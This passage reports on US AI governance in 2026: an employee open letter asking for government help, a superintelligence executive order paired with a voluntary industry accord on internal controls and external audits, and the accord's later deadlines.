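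In July 2026, staff at AI companies also asked for government help in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Like Carlsmith's essay, the letter weakens the old fear that calls for regulation would turn the whole industry hostile, though it does not show that governments would use new powers well.

On the day Trump signed the order about terminology, he and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump then put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that includes Vance and the Treasury secretary, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces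 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

The accord gained some deadlines on 3 December, when the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company that misses these dates will not break any law, but Arnold & Porter's lawyers think such promises can still matter because over time they may shape what people expect of any responsible developer, including those that never signed.
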